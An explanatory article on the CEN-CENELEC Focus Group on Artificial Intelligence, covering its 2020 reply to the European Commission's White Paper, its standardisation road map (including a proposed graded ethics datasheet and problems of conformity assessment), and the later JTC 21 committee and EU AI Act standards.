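# The CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence and its 2020 road map

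## Why the Focus Group was set up, who belonged to it and how it worked

The CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary group of experts that advised two European standards bodies in 2019 and 2020 on which artificial intelligence (AI) standards Europe needed. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, deals with standards in general, and CENELEC is its counterpart for electrical engineering. The group could recommend standards but not write them. It produced two documents, a reply to the European Commission's White Paper on regulating AI (June 2020) and a road map for AI standardisation (September 2020). Once it had finished, CEN and CENELEC disbanded it and handed its papers to a permanent committee, JTC 21, according to the European Commission's plan for standardisation in information and communication technology.

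Standards can have legal effects in the EU, which helps explain why more than 80 experts spent time on a list of recommended standards.

### European standards and their legal effect

Experts in a technical committee draft the text of a European standard. The national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, collect comments on it at home and then vote. If the vote succeeds, every member has to publish the text unaltered as its own national standard and withdraw any conflicting older one. CEN and CENELEC had members in 34 countries at the time of CEN-CENELEC's *Work Programme 2019* (2019), so one vote can settle a technical question well beyond the EU's borders.

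Experts take part through their country's national body. *KI-Normung und -Standardisierung auf nationaler, europäischer und internationaler Ebene*, a set of slides from June 2019 by DIN's head of government relations (Gabler, 2019), explains the arrangement. Each national body runs "mirror committees", which follow the work of one or more committees abroad, discuss the drafts, agree on a national position and send delegates to the meetings. Experts who never travel can still give their views through the mirror committee.

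Following a standard is normally voluntary. Harmonised standards are a special case, because the Commission formally asks the standards bodies to write them in support of a particular EU law. The law sets out in general terms what a product must achieve, and the standard supplies the technical detail. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show by its own means that its product complies.

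For 2019, for example, CEN-CENELEC and the telecommunications standards body ETSI planned a third version of a standard on accessible digital products, which CEN-CENELEC put forward for citation under the 2016 directive on public-sector websites and apps. A town hall that built its website to the cited standard could rely on that to show that it had met the directive. Citation is a separate step, however, and can be slow. In CEN-CENELEC's *Work Programme 2021* (2021), the director general of the two bodies was still writing about a backlog of standards waiting to be cited.

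In 2019 the EU had no AI law for standards to support. NEN, the Dutch standards body, said the lack of a legal framework was one reason for the uncertainty around AI, in a press release reported by the Dutch health-care news site Skipr (*Focusgroep werkt aan Europese standaarden voor AI en big data*). The Focus Group therefore had to work out which standards Europe would need before anyone knew what the law would require.

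### International work comes first

CEN and CENELEC start from international work on most subjects, because two agreements tie them to the international standards bodies. The Vienna Agreement links CEN with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the Frankfurt Agreement links CENELEC with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Danish Standards, the Danish national body, sums up the Vienna Agreement as an "international first" principle. If ISO is already working on a subject, CEN prefers to adopt the result rather than write a rival text. For example, an ISO committee led the work on the vocabulary for security and resilience, and CEN took it forward in parallel as a European standard.

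Under the Frankfurt Agreement, CENELEC and IEC plan new work together and vote on it in parallel. As a result, over 72% of CENELEC's standards were identical to IEC's in 2019, by CEN-CENELEC's count, and another 6% drew on them.

Neither agreement stops Europe from writing its own standards, and EU law sometimes gives it reason to. The joint committee on cybersecurity expected to finish a European standard in 2021 on data protection "by design and by default", which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires. CEN-CENELEC listed this project alongside the same committee's cooperation with ISO and IEC. This set a precedent for using international standards as the base and adding European ones where EU law required more.

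International standards work on AI began before the European work. ISO and IEC set up a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), in November 2017, and it held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018 (Cassagnes, 2018, *Outcomes of inaugural plenary meeting*). Gabler counted 26 participating and 12 observing members by June 2019. Canada led the working group on basic concepts and terms, the United States the one on big data, Japan the one on use cases and China the one on computational methods. Two European countries also led groups: Ireland the one on trustworthiness, and Germany a joint group on how organisations should govern their use of AI.

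The Irish-led group already had projects on bias, the robustness of neural networks, risk management, and ethical and societal concerns, which were close to the subjects European policy-makers cared about most. If SC 42 was going to cover these subjects, and the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements favoured adopting international work, it was fair to ask why a European committee was needed.

One could argue that the Focus Group had little purpose, especially as it started late. *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of five standards organisations, describes the other four (IEEE, ISO/IEC, ITU-T and ETSI) as already several years into their AI work when CEN and CENELEC launched the group. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, had begun its project on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016, and according to the European Commission,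 over 700 volunteers contributed to it. Another committee risked duplicating existing work. Patrick Bezombes, the Focus Group's co-chair, listed the fragmentation and overlap of AI standards work among the challenges ahead (Bezombes, 2021, in *AI and Cybersecurity*).

The opposing argument is that SC 42 writes for the whole world. Its members include the national bodies of the United States and China, which are not obliged to match a text to European values or a future European law. An international standard on risk management might be good and still omit something that an EU regulation requires. The only way to find out whether this was likely was to compare SC 42's programme with EU policy item by item, which was roughly the job the Focus Group was given.

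### The mandate and the date of founding

The idea of a road map is older than the group. CEN and CENELEC held a one-day workshop on trustworthy AI in Belgium on 18 September 2018, focused on smart consumer products and industrial manufacturing. The announcement, CORDIS's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2018), listed "a roadmap for AI standardisation" as the planned output. For the workshop's policy background, the organisers drew on the Commission's April 2018 communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, and took from it a list of challenges: deployment, interoperability, scalability, safety and liability.

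When CEN-CENELEC explained the Focus Group's purpose two years later, it repeated the list almost word for word, with two changes. It added "societal acceptability/concerns" to the challenges and cited the White Paper of February 2020 alongside the 2018 communication as their source. The White Paper cannot have prompted the group's creation, because the group was already at work when it came out. Still, the changes suggest that the reasons for the group shifted from industrial questions towards social ones while it was working. Ethics had a place from early on, however. The Dutch IT magazine Computable described the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group as important input for the standards. The Commission had set up this advisory group of researchers, business people and civil-society representatives in June 2018.

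The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which steer the two organisations' technical work, gave the group its mandate. They asked it to identify specific European requirements for AI and to write a road map, but excluded the development of standards. According to the European Commission, the group also explored whether CEN and CENELEC should have their own AI committee. The road map names the Technical Boards as the source of the mandate, and it is a better authority on this point than Computable, which reported that the group was working on behalf of the Commission. A formal request from the Commission is the first step towards harmonised standards with legal effect, and the Commission planned its first such request on AI only for 2022. In 2019 the standards bodies were acting on their own initiative, expecting a request to follow.

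Sources disagree on when the group was founded. The European Commission gives December 2018, Bezombes and CEN-CENELEC give 2019 without a month, and Computable gives May 2019. April 2019 is also cited. Most likely, the Technical Boards decided to set up the group in December 2018 and it began meeting the following spring. CEN-CENELEC's programme for 2019 is consistent with this. CEN-CENELEC closed the text on 6 December 2018, and the chapter on digital society does not mention an AI group, although the introduction mentions AI as part of the programme. This explanation is still an inference, because none of these accounts distinguishes the decision from the first meeting.

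### Who took part

The group had over 70 experts by June 2020 and over 80 by September. Germany and France led it. Gabler lists the convenors as AFNOR for France and, for Germany, DIN together with DKE, the electrotechnical standards body. Bezombes still presented himself as co-chair at a conference on cybersecurity standards in February 2021.

Organisations could take part in the Focus Group through their national standards bodies. In February 2019, NEN had set up a Dutch committee on AI, which was a member of the Focus Group on behalf of the Netherlands. A Dutch hospital or software company that wanted a say in European AI standards could join the NEN committee, as Skipr advised its readers to do.

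In Germany, the DIN committee on AI had 36 active experts in May 2019. Such committees usually had fewer than 21, so interest was unusually high. Its members came from business, research, public authorities, and organisations for consumer protection and workplace safety. Gabler's slides also show that the committee was responsible for mirroring both SC 42 and the Focus Group. It sent 12 delegates to SC 42 itself and 10 to the working group on trustworthiness.

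People who sat on both bodies knew what SC 42 was drafting and could spot gaps before publication. This overlap may also have made the group readier to trust SC 42's work than a panel of outsiders would have been, though this is hard to prove. Bezombes did end up close to the international position. He expected most SC 42 standards to become the basis of European ones, and saw room for separate European initiatives on safety, ethics and sovereignty. He also listed security, with a question mark.

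### The call for use cases

In July 2019 the Focus Group tried to gather evidence from industry by writing to all the technical committees of CEN and CENELEC to ask for use cases, that is, descriptions of particular applications of AI. It asked the committees because those that write standards for sectors such as machinery, railways and medical devices know how AI is used there. With enough use cases, the group could have checked which needs the existing standards did not meet and which of those needs were specific to Europe.

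Only eight committees answered the call. They sent 29 use cases, some of which came from a single member and did not represent the whole committee's view. CEN-CENELEC had 100 technical bodies in just three of its fourteen business sectors (44 in digital society, 34 in electrotechnology and 22 in chemicals), according to its programme for that year, even if some of them were short-lived workshops with little reason to reply.

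In the road map, the group called the contributions uneven and judged SC 42's own collection, which then held more than 80 use cases, to be better. The weak response doesn't show that European industry had no needs beyond what SC 42 offered, since many committees may not have thought about AI yet in the summer of 2019. But the group, whose task was to identify such needs, could not base the case for separate European standards on the use cases and had to rely more on EU policy. In 2021 Bezombes described its method as mapping existing and future international standards against that policy, in regular exchanges with the Commission.

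At the end of November 2020, CEN-CENELEC still expected the Focus Group to continue through 2021, working on European use cases, monitoring SC 42 and putting the road map into practice. In March 2021, the announcement *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* made JTC 21 responsible for developing and adopting AI standards.

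## The June 2020 reply to the Commission's White Paper on AI

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for an EU law on AI and was open for comment from 19 February to 14 June 2020. The Commission wanted binding requirements only for "high-risk" applications. An application would count as high-risk if it was in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use was also risky. The law would list these sectors exhaustively.

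High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight. Extra rules would apply to remote biometric identification, such as identifying people in a public square by comparing their faces with a database. A conformity assessment before sale, by testing, inspection or certification, would check compliance with most of these rules. Suppliers of other AI products could join a voluntary quality-label scheme.

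CEN and CENELEC had good reason to reply to the White Paper. The Commission expected standards to spell out the legal requirements in more detail, and it wanted the European standards organisations' input on new assessment procedures.

### One reply among more than 1,250

The Focus Group's reply made 34 recommendations under 12 themes, and CEN and CENELEC issued it as their official response. This gave it more weight than a paper from a temporary group of experts would have had, because CEN and CENELEC would probably have to write the harmonised standards. Besides the arguments below, the group commented on labelling, explainability, simulated testing and digital sovereignty.

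The consultation drew over 1,250 replies, counting both survey answers and separate position papers, according to *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from the microelectronics industry association AENEAS. Because so many others replied, a match between CEN-CENELEC's reply and the later law is weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence would be a match on advice that only CEN-CENELEC gave, or a passage in which the Commission credited CEN-CENELEC.

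### The definition of AI

In the White Paper, the European Commission described AI as "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power". The Focus Group objected that this definition could cover almost any software. A payroll program, for example, combines all three. The Focus Group recommended that the law draw on the terminology standards SC 42 was preparing. One practical argument for this is that companies could use the same definition of AI for the law and for the standards supporting it.

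The objection was common. Keidanren, the Japanese business federation, also found the definition too broad. The German initiative appliedAI criticised the plan to regulate a technology so hard to define in its *Response to European Commission's White Paper on AI* (2020).

The Commission took its definition from the OECD instead. In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposed AI Act, its staff preferred the OECD's wording because it was "technology neutral and future proof". The OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. To make the law more certain, they suggested adding a list of techniques. The April 2021 proposal, which the Council of the European Union (2021) reproduced in a table for member states' comments, had an annex listing techniques that included machine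 learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods. KI Bundesverband, the German AI association, and six sister organisations complained that this still covered almost any software.

The EU's legislators later dropped the list. The Act as adopted, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output. An introductory recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so an ordinary payroll program does not qualify.

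The law thus addressed the group's objection but did not adopt its remedy. It isn't clear that the remedy would have worked. SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for human-defined objectives. On its own, that definition is hardly narrower than the OECD's. Using it would have kept the law and the standards consistent, but a court might still have been unsure whether the definition covered the payroll program.

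### Regulating what an application does

In recommendation 6.1 the group went further and argued that the law's scope should depend on what an application does, not on whether it uses AI. Suppose two programs rank job applicants. One has learned from past hiring decisions, while the other adds up points from a table that a personnel manager wrote. An applicant suffers the same harm if either program wrongly rejects them, but a law on AI may cover only the first.

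In the White Paper, the Commission justified singling out AI by arguing that opaque systems make it hard to detect and prove breaches of existing law, including the law against discrimination. A rejected applicant's lawyer can read a table of points but may be unable to work out how a neural network reached its decision. This is a fair argument for treating the two programs differently, although it is weaker for AI systems that are easy to inspect.

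The law did not follow this advice. Both the proposal and the adopted Act apply only to AI systems, and they sort applications by purpose after establishing that a system is AI. KI Bundesverband and its partners raised the same problem in 2021, pointing out that a company could carry out some prohibited or high-risk uses without AI.

The group's first two recommendations are in some tension. The narrower the definition of AI, the more a program's legal treatment depends on how its developers built it. The broad list of techniques in the 2021 proposal would have covered more of the simple hiring programs, and in that respect was closer to recommendation 6.1 than the final text was. A precise vocabulary is compatible with a law that doesn't depend on it, but only if the vocabulary does little to limit the law's scope.

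### Which uses count as high-risk

The choice of test for high risk mattered because an application that did not meet it would be exempt from the new requirements. By the European Commission's count, 42.5% of respondents to the consultation supported limiting the requirements to high-risk applications and 30.6% had doubts. Among small and medium-sized companies, 51% supported the limit and 21% had doubts.

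The Focus Group objected to the order of the two tests. If the sector comes first, nobody examines how an application is used in a "low-risk" sector, even though serious risks arise there too. The Commission had partly conceded this in the White Paper by proposing exceptions. For example, AI for recruitment, which takes place in every sector, would always count as high-risk.

The White Paper's example of a hospital appointment system shows a further difficulty. Healthcare would pass the sector test, but the system would fail the second test and escape the requirements, because the Commission thought that a flaw in appointment scheduling would not normally be serious enough to justify legislation. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, its reply to the consultation, disputed this, arguing that a mistake could be fatal if the system gave the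 wrong priority to a patient who needed life-saving treatment. The risk depends largely on whether the system only finds free slots or also decides who can wait, which the term "appointment system" leaves unclear.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also recommended revising the definition of high risk, as Agence Europe reported in July 2020. In *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the think tank cep found the definition too imprecise to give legal certainty.

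By April 2021 the Commission had given up the sector test. Its staff wrote that broad sectors were "not really helpful to identify specific high risk use cases". They argued that document management in the justice system may be low-risk, while an application in a supposedly low-risk sector may be dangerous. The European Parliament had meanwhile supported a test based on sectors and uses, which the Commission also rejected. The Focus Group had itself argued that applications in supposedly low-risk sectors may be dangerous. However, the Commission credited no respondent when it explained the decision, and the Scottish reply shows that the standards bodies were not the only ones to make this criticism.

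The Act has two routes into the high-risk category. The first is for AI in products that already need a third-party conformity assessment under other EU laws. These products include machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). The second is for specific uses listed in an annex, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the policy paper that accompanied the proposal, bases the classification on a system's intended purpose and on how severe and how likely the harm is.

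To draw up the annex, the Commission's staff started with 132 use cases from ISO/IEC TR 24030, a draft report by SC 42. They checked each one against criteria such as whether people could opt out and whether the outcome was reversible, and also considered uses that the Parliament and respondents to the consultation had suggested. The Commission's account of this is direct evidence that standards work contributed to the law, but the use cases came from SC 42, not the Focus Group's own, much smaller collection.

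The law only partly followed the group's advice to drop the sector test. The annex sorts its uses into eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. ECNL (2022), a civil-society organisation, criticised the proposal because the Commission could add new uses only within these areas. The adopted Act keeps this limit, so a dangerous use that falls outside the eight areas and is not part of a regulated product cannot be added without new legislation.

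In the hospital example, the adopted annex covers systems for emergency patient triage but not appointment scheduling as such. A program that ranks non-emergency patients by urgency is harder to classify. The Act also lets a provider show that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Classification was still unsettled in July 2026. The Commission was preparing guidelines on it, and the software industry association BSA responded to the *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026).

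### Risks to society and the environment

In recommendation 7.7 the group asked for risks to society and the environment to count as well. The Commission had already written in the White Paper that AI's effects should be considered from the perspective of society as a whole, and that a system's environmental impact mattered throughout its life. But the Commission's proposed test for high risk concentrated on safety, consumer rights and fundamental rights.

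The 2021 proposal was similar in this respect. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* collects amendments from the negotiations that would add democracy, the rule of law and the environment to the law's concerns, and Article 1 of the adopted Act names all three. The annex also gained AI systems intended to influence elections. But to add a use to the annex, the Commission still has to show a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that advises farmers on pesticide doses could badly damage rivers without meeting that condition, unless the damage also affected people's health or rights.

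The Act's stated aims therefore resemble the group's advice, but its method of classification differs. The wider aims entered the Act during the legislative negotiations, well after the Commission had read the reply, so a direct link is harder to establish.

### How organisations manage AI

Recommendation 7.8 was that standards for how organisations manage AI should complement product requirements. For a program that detects skin cancer, a product requirement might concern the error rate, while a management system standard would cover who approves new versions, who investigates complaints and what the company does when accuracy drops.

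This is useful for AI because the product can change after the test. The White Paper warned that systems that learn from experience might need repeated assessments. The word "complement" in the recommendation is important, though, because a company can follow good procedures and still sell a program that misses tumours.

The White Paper's list of requirements did not include a duty to have a quality management system. Article 17 of the 2021 proposal for the AI Act introduced one for providers of high-risk systems, and the adopted Act keeps it. The system must include written policies and procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

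The duty to run a quality management system appeared between the group's reply and the Commission's proposal, but it may have come from existing product law rather than the group's advice. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 EU decision on product safety law. That decision already included procedures for assessing a manufacturer's quality system, and the Commission had cited it in the White Paper as a model. Medical device makers also had a legal duty to run a quality management system before the Commission drafted the AI Act.

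Article 17 is also narrower than the recommendation. It binds only providers of high-risk systems and is meant to ensure compliance with the Act. A hospital that buys the skin cancer program has other duties, such as human oversight, but Article 17 does not require it to set up a management system for all its AI. The evidence shows only that the law resembles the advice here. JTC 21 later took on the standard for the Article 17 duty.

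### Research for standards to rest on

The reply also addressed research funding. The Commission wanted AI systems to be robust, their results reproducible and their training data "sufficiently representative". To turn these requirements into a standard, a committee needs an accepted way to measure each property. Without one, it can tell a company to document its tests but has little basis for deciding which results are good enough.

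In 2021 the European Commission assumed that a large set of harmonised standards could be ready within three to four years. That is enough time for committees to write down established methods, but little time if researchers still have to develop them.

The AI Act could not really follow this advice, because it regulates AI systems and does not allocate research budgets. In the policy paper published with it, the European Commission planned to invest €1 billion a year in AI through two EU programmes and to bring total public and private investment to €20 billion a year. This funding was for AI in general. The €20 billion target was already in the White Paper, published four months before CEN and CENELEC replied.

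## The September 2020 road map: gaps, priorities and proposed standards

In its September 2020 road map, the Focus Group set out which AI standards Europe needed and who should write them. It started from existing work. In 2019, five standards organisations had 35 AI projects under way: 15 at IEEE, 14 at ISO and IEC, three at ETSI, two at ITU-T (the telecommunications standards arm of a UN agency) and one at CEN-CENELEC. They had published only six standards.

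None of the five explicitly covered European values and rights, or the competitiveness of European industry. SC 42 was already working on bias and IEEE on ethics, but neither effort took European rights as its starting point. The finding on competitiveness is less informative, since a committee with American, Chinese and Japanese members was unlikely to work on helping European firms compete.

Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, singled out the road map's demand that harmonised standards reflect "fundamental European values and human rights". Ho-Dac, a law professor and a volunteer on the French AI standards committee, called the demand essential but pointed out that nobody had yet specified how to meet it. The Focus Group's proposal on ethics came closest to doing so.

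### Seven priority themes

The group prioritized seven of 13 themes: accountability, quality, data for AI, security and privacy, ethics, engineering, and safety. The names are abstract and overlap, so they are easier to understand when applied to one product, such as a program that looks for fractures in X-rays.

Accountability concerns whether the developer, the hospital or the radiologist answers for a missed fracture. Quality concerns how to specify and measure the program's performance, and data for AI concerns whether the training images resemble those of the hospital's patients. Security and privacy cover attackers tampering with the images and leaks of patient records. Ethics includes whether the program works equally well for different groups of patients and whether patients know that software was involved. Engineering covers the methods for building, testing and maintaining the program,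 and safety covers the physical harm that a wrong result could cause.

The COVID-19 pandemic illustrated the data problem. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) recount in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* that researchers hurried to build AI tools to diagnose the disease, but several reviews found that none had made a real difference. Poor data was a major reason. Britain's Alan Turing Institute blamed differing data standards and missing documentation, which made it hard to combine datasets or check them for bias.

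Developers in Germany and Korea need much the same test methods and ways of documenting datasets, but a standard on privacy has to fit the EU's data protection law. Choosing the themes therefore did not settle who should write the standards.

### Dividing the work with SC 42

The group's rule was that CEN and CENELEC should adopt international standards where they fit, follow international work without duplicating it, and write European standards only for the rest. Annex D of the road map applied this rule in a table of 24 rows, assigning four wholly or partly to SC 42 and about 17 to a new European committee.

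That is a lot of European work, given the rule that international standards come first. One likely explanation is that the group was listing what Europe still lacked, so subjects that SC 42 already covered well had less reason to appear. A European committee given a subject could also adopt SC 42's standards instead of writing every text from scratch, and Bezombes expected it to adopt most of them.

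There is a clear case for leaving vocabulary to SC 42. A separate European vocabulary would give a company that sells in both Europe and Japan two definitions of the same term, with little benefit to anyone. In June, the group had already recommended SC 42's terms for the AI law.

Ethics is different because SC 42's 2022 document on ethical and societal concerns is, as Ho-Dac notes, a technical report, which only provides information. It contains no requirements that a company could show it meets. If CEN and CENELEC had simply adopted it, they would still have lacked such requirements for ethics.

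Relying on international work also affects who can influence the standards. According to Gornet and Maxwell's *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), associations that represent consumers, workers or small businesses have no official right to take part in ISO's and IEC's work. They can try to participate through a national body, as consumer organisations did on Germany's AI committee, but they must then persuade the rest of the national delegation. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, wanted the European bodies to do more than adopt international standards that might not reflect European values. A European committee can still reject or supplement an SC 42 text, but by then others have made most of the choices in it.

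### The ethics datasheet

The group proposed that standards should describe a system's ethical properties and that the law should determine what is acceptable. A standard could, for example, specify how to measure how often a recruitment program wrongly rejects women compared with men. Legislators and courts would decide how large a difference to tolerate.

The description would take the form of a graded datasheet modelled on the EU energy label. A refrigerator manufacturer, for example, measures the appliance's electricity use with an agreed test, finds the corresponding class and prints it on a coloured scale. Description and judgement are separate in this case, because the label only reports efficiency, while other EU rules on product design keep the least efficient models off the market.

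A recruitment program might get a B for transparency and a D for fairness on an AI datasheet. A city council could require at least a B for both, while a company that only wanted a program to suggest music for its lobby could ignore the fairness grade. Grading is more flexible than the voluntary quality label in the Commission's White Paper, which a product would either have or not have.

The group saw several difficulties with its idea. Unlike electricity use, fairness and transparency have no unit of measurement. Users would also struggle to verify the grades. Anyone can plug a refrigerator into a meter, but a rejected job applicant sees only one decision and has no access to the thousands of others needed to calculate an error rate. Finally, a refrigerator's efficiency is more or less fixed when it leaves the factory, whereas a developer can update an AI system the day after it is graded,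 and some systems continue to learn from new data.

Verification may be the hardest of these to fix by better standards alone, because an agreed test is of little use to a consumer group without access to the system. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) points out that private providers hold much of the relevant knowledge, which makes it hard for outsiders to replicate or contest an assessment.

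### Can a standard describe without judging?

Critics of putting fundamental rights into standards question whether anyone can describe fairness without taking sides. Gornet and Maxwell give the example of COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend. It penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness but not by another.

Both results can be correct. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. In both groups the program finds 80% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, 4 of them wrongly. Among people who will not reoffend, it flags 20% in group A (10 of 50) but only 5% in group B (4 of 80). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program sometimes flags the wrong people,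 it cannot in practice make all three percentages equal across the groups.

A datasheet could list all three and let readers decide which matters, but turning them into a grade is harder. If a face recognition system wrongly matches 1% of people in four ethnic groups and 6% in a fifth, its average across the groups is 2%, the same as for a system with 2% in every group. A grade based on the average would treat the two as equally fair. Comparing the best and worst groups would distinguish them, but Gornet and Maxwell warn that the result can change completely with a slight change in the test's parameters.

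The 2022 paper on normative challenges goes further and treats the choice of a metric as a value judgement. In medicine it is usually worse to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm, while in criminal law it is usually worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Using one scale for both would impose the priorities of one field on the other. Grades may also give the impression that a product's respect for a fundamental right can be expressed as a percentage. A grade of C is unremarkable for energy efficiency, but for non-discrimination it suggests that a moderate amount of discrimination is normal.

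Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that even ordinary safety standards involve value judgements, because standards bodies have to choose how much risk is acceptable. They use this point to question the whole system of harmonised standards, not to defend extending it to rights. Safety and rights also differ, because a permitted level of discrimination would be hard to defend in court in a way that a minimum fire resistance for a door is not.

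The objections apply mainly to the grades. Gornet and Maxwell themselves accept standards that define the known measures of fairness and how to calculate them, provided that the standards do not set a threshold, decide which measure is right for a given use or settle a trade-off between fairness and performance. Laux and colleagues propose something similar, called "ethical disclosure by default". Providers would have to carry out a minimum set of tests and publish the results in a standard form, so that people with the legitimacy to decide, such as local authorities or judges, could use them to do so. This is close to the Focus Group's datasheet without the letter grades. It keeps most of the benefit but loses the label's main attraction, that a shopper can read it in seconds.

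The division of labour also requires the law to settle the questions left to it, and it is not clear that it does. As *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains, the AI Act demands an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying what that is or how to determine it, and European standards bodies typically avoid such questions too. If neither the law nor the standard gives an answer, the developer has to decide. Laux and colleagues had predicted this outcome, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also doubted that either the Act or its standards would resolve the political questions.

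General standards are poorly suited to filling the gap, because a standard that covers both tumour detection and exam marking can hardly set one acceptable error rate. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) cites advice from the Commission's Joint Research Centre that the standards for the AI Act should consist of a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary.

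This creates a particular difficulty for harmonised standards, because they carry a presumption of conformity. If a standard only required providers to measure fairness and print the result, a provider could print an E and still claim the presumption. The datasheet was therefore better suited to public purchasing or voluntary labelling than to the harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC hoped to write, unless the law itself set a minimum grade.

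ISO had faced this problem with ISO 26000, its 2010 standard on social responsibility. Laux and colleagues describe how ISO's consumer policy committee wanted a standard against which organisations could be certified. An advisory group with members from business, labour and environmental organisations objected that governments, not ISO, had the authority to set social obligations. ISO published guidance without requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it. The datasheet was a way to avoid this outcome by standardising the measurements and leaving others to set the obligations.

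Some critics object to the process as much as to the content. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the time required, complex procedures and industry dominance kept most civil-society groups from participating meaningfully in standards work. The Weizenbaum Institute in Germany warns that the Act may rely too much on private governance. Ho-Dac accepts much of this criticism but argues that the process should be reformed, for instance by giving everyone free access to harmonised standards and involving members of the European Parliament in the drafting. Developers will make choices that affect people's rights in any case, and they need methods for anticipating the effects. On this view, the law still determines which risks are acceptable, as the Focus Group wanted.

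### Unsolved problems in conformity assessment

Even with a clear threshold, an assessor has to find out whether a system meets it, and the Focus Group had no general way to do this for neural networks. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule that the assessor could check, such as "a dark line across the bone is a fracture", so the assessor has to rely largely on tests.

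Tests give limited assurance. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen X-rays, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But this figure applies only to X-rays like those in the test. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating more children, it may no longer hold.

Explainability, which the group had also raised in its June reply, could help inspectors find faults that test results might hide, such as a network relying on a label in the corner of the image instead of the bone. However, explainability tools usually simplify what the network does, and a plausible explanation may be wrong. Patients and inspectors also need different explanations, so a requirement that a system be "explainable" is vague unless it specifies who the explanation is for.

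Testing is still needed when a person checks the results, because people tend to trust machines too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the best check might be to test this tendency by experiment for each human oversight scheme, but says legislators and standards bodies would probably be reluctant to impose the cost on every high-risk system. The paper's cheaper alternative is a checklist of known causes and remedies. An assessor can complete a checklist in an afternoon, but it will not show whether, for example, the radiologists in a particular hospital catch the program's mistakes.

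When a system keeps learning after sale, its certificate may describe a version that no longer exists. Assessing the system again after every change would be very expensive, and forbidding changes would defeat the purpose of a system that learns. A compromise is to agree on the permitted changes in advance. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act moved in this direction. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius list "pre-determined changes" among the things a provider had to document, along with techniques to ensure "continuous compliance". *Balancing Security and Privacy* explains that the adopted Act requires a new assessment for a "substantial modification". This leaves open how to treat small changes that add up. A recruitment program that retrains every week may never change much from one week to the next and yet rank applicants quite differently after a year.

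Simulation lets engineers test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. A driverless car may cover a huge distance before a child runs out from behind a bus in fog, but a simulator can produce the scene thousands of times in a night. The results are only as good as the simulator, so it needs validating too. If the simulated fog affects the car's camera less than real fog does, the car may pass the test and still hit a child on the road. Engineers can compare the simulator with real drives in common situations, but they have the least real data on the rare situations they want it for.

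### Sovereignty and the next step

The group reached no consensus on the risks to digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to control the digital technology it depends on. A hospital that runs its X-ray program on an American company's servers could follow every international standard and still lose the program if the company withdraws the service. A standard meant to prevent this might require European suppliers, which would be hard to reconcile with the road map's policy of adopting international standards wherever they fit.

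The group was clearer about how to organise the work. It recommended that CEN and CENELEC build on SC 42's standards and that a new European committee fill most of the gaps, including the need for standards reflecting European values and rights. The two bodies could set up such a committee on their own authority, without waiting for the Commission to propose a law.

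## What became of the proposals: JTC 21 and the AI Act standards

In March 2021 CEN and CENELEC announced JTC 21, the European committee proposed in the road map, and it began work in June. Germany and France had led the Focus Group, but Danish Standards took on the new committee's secretariat.

The announcement did not mention the road map. CEN-CENELEC credited two other documents, the reply to the White Paper and a German road map for AI standards. About 300 experts had worked on the latter, according to DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence*, and they presented it to the federal government on 30 November 2020. They made five central recommendations:

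- common data models, so that AI systems from different companies can exchange data
- a basic security standard for all AI
- a quick first check of whether a system could endanger people's rights or democratic values at all
- a national testing programme called "Trusted AI"
- an analysis of use cases to find out which standards industry needs

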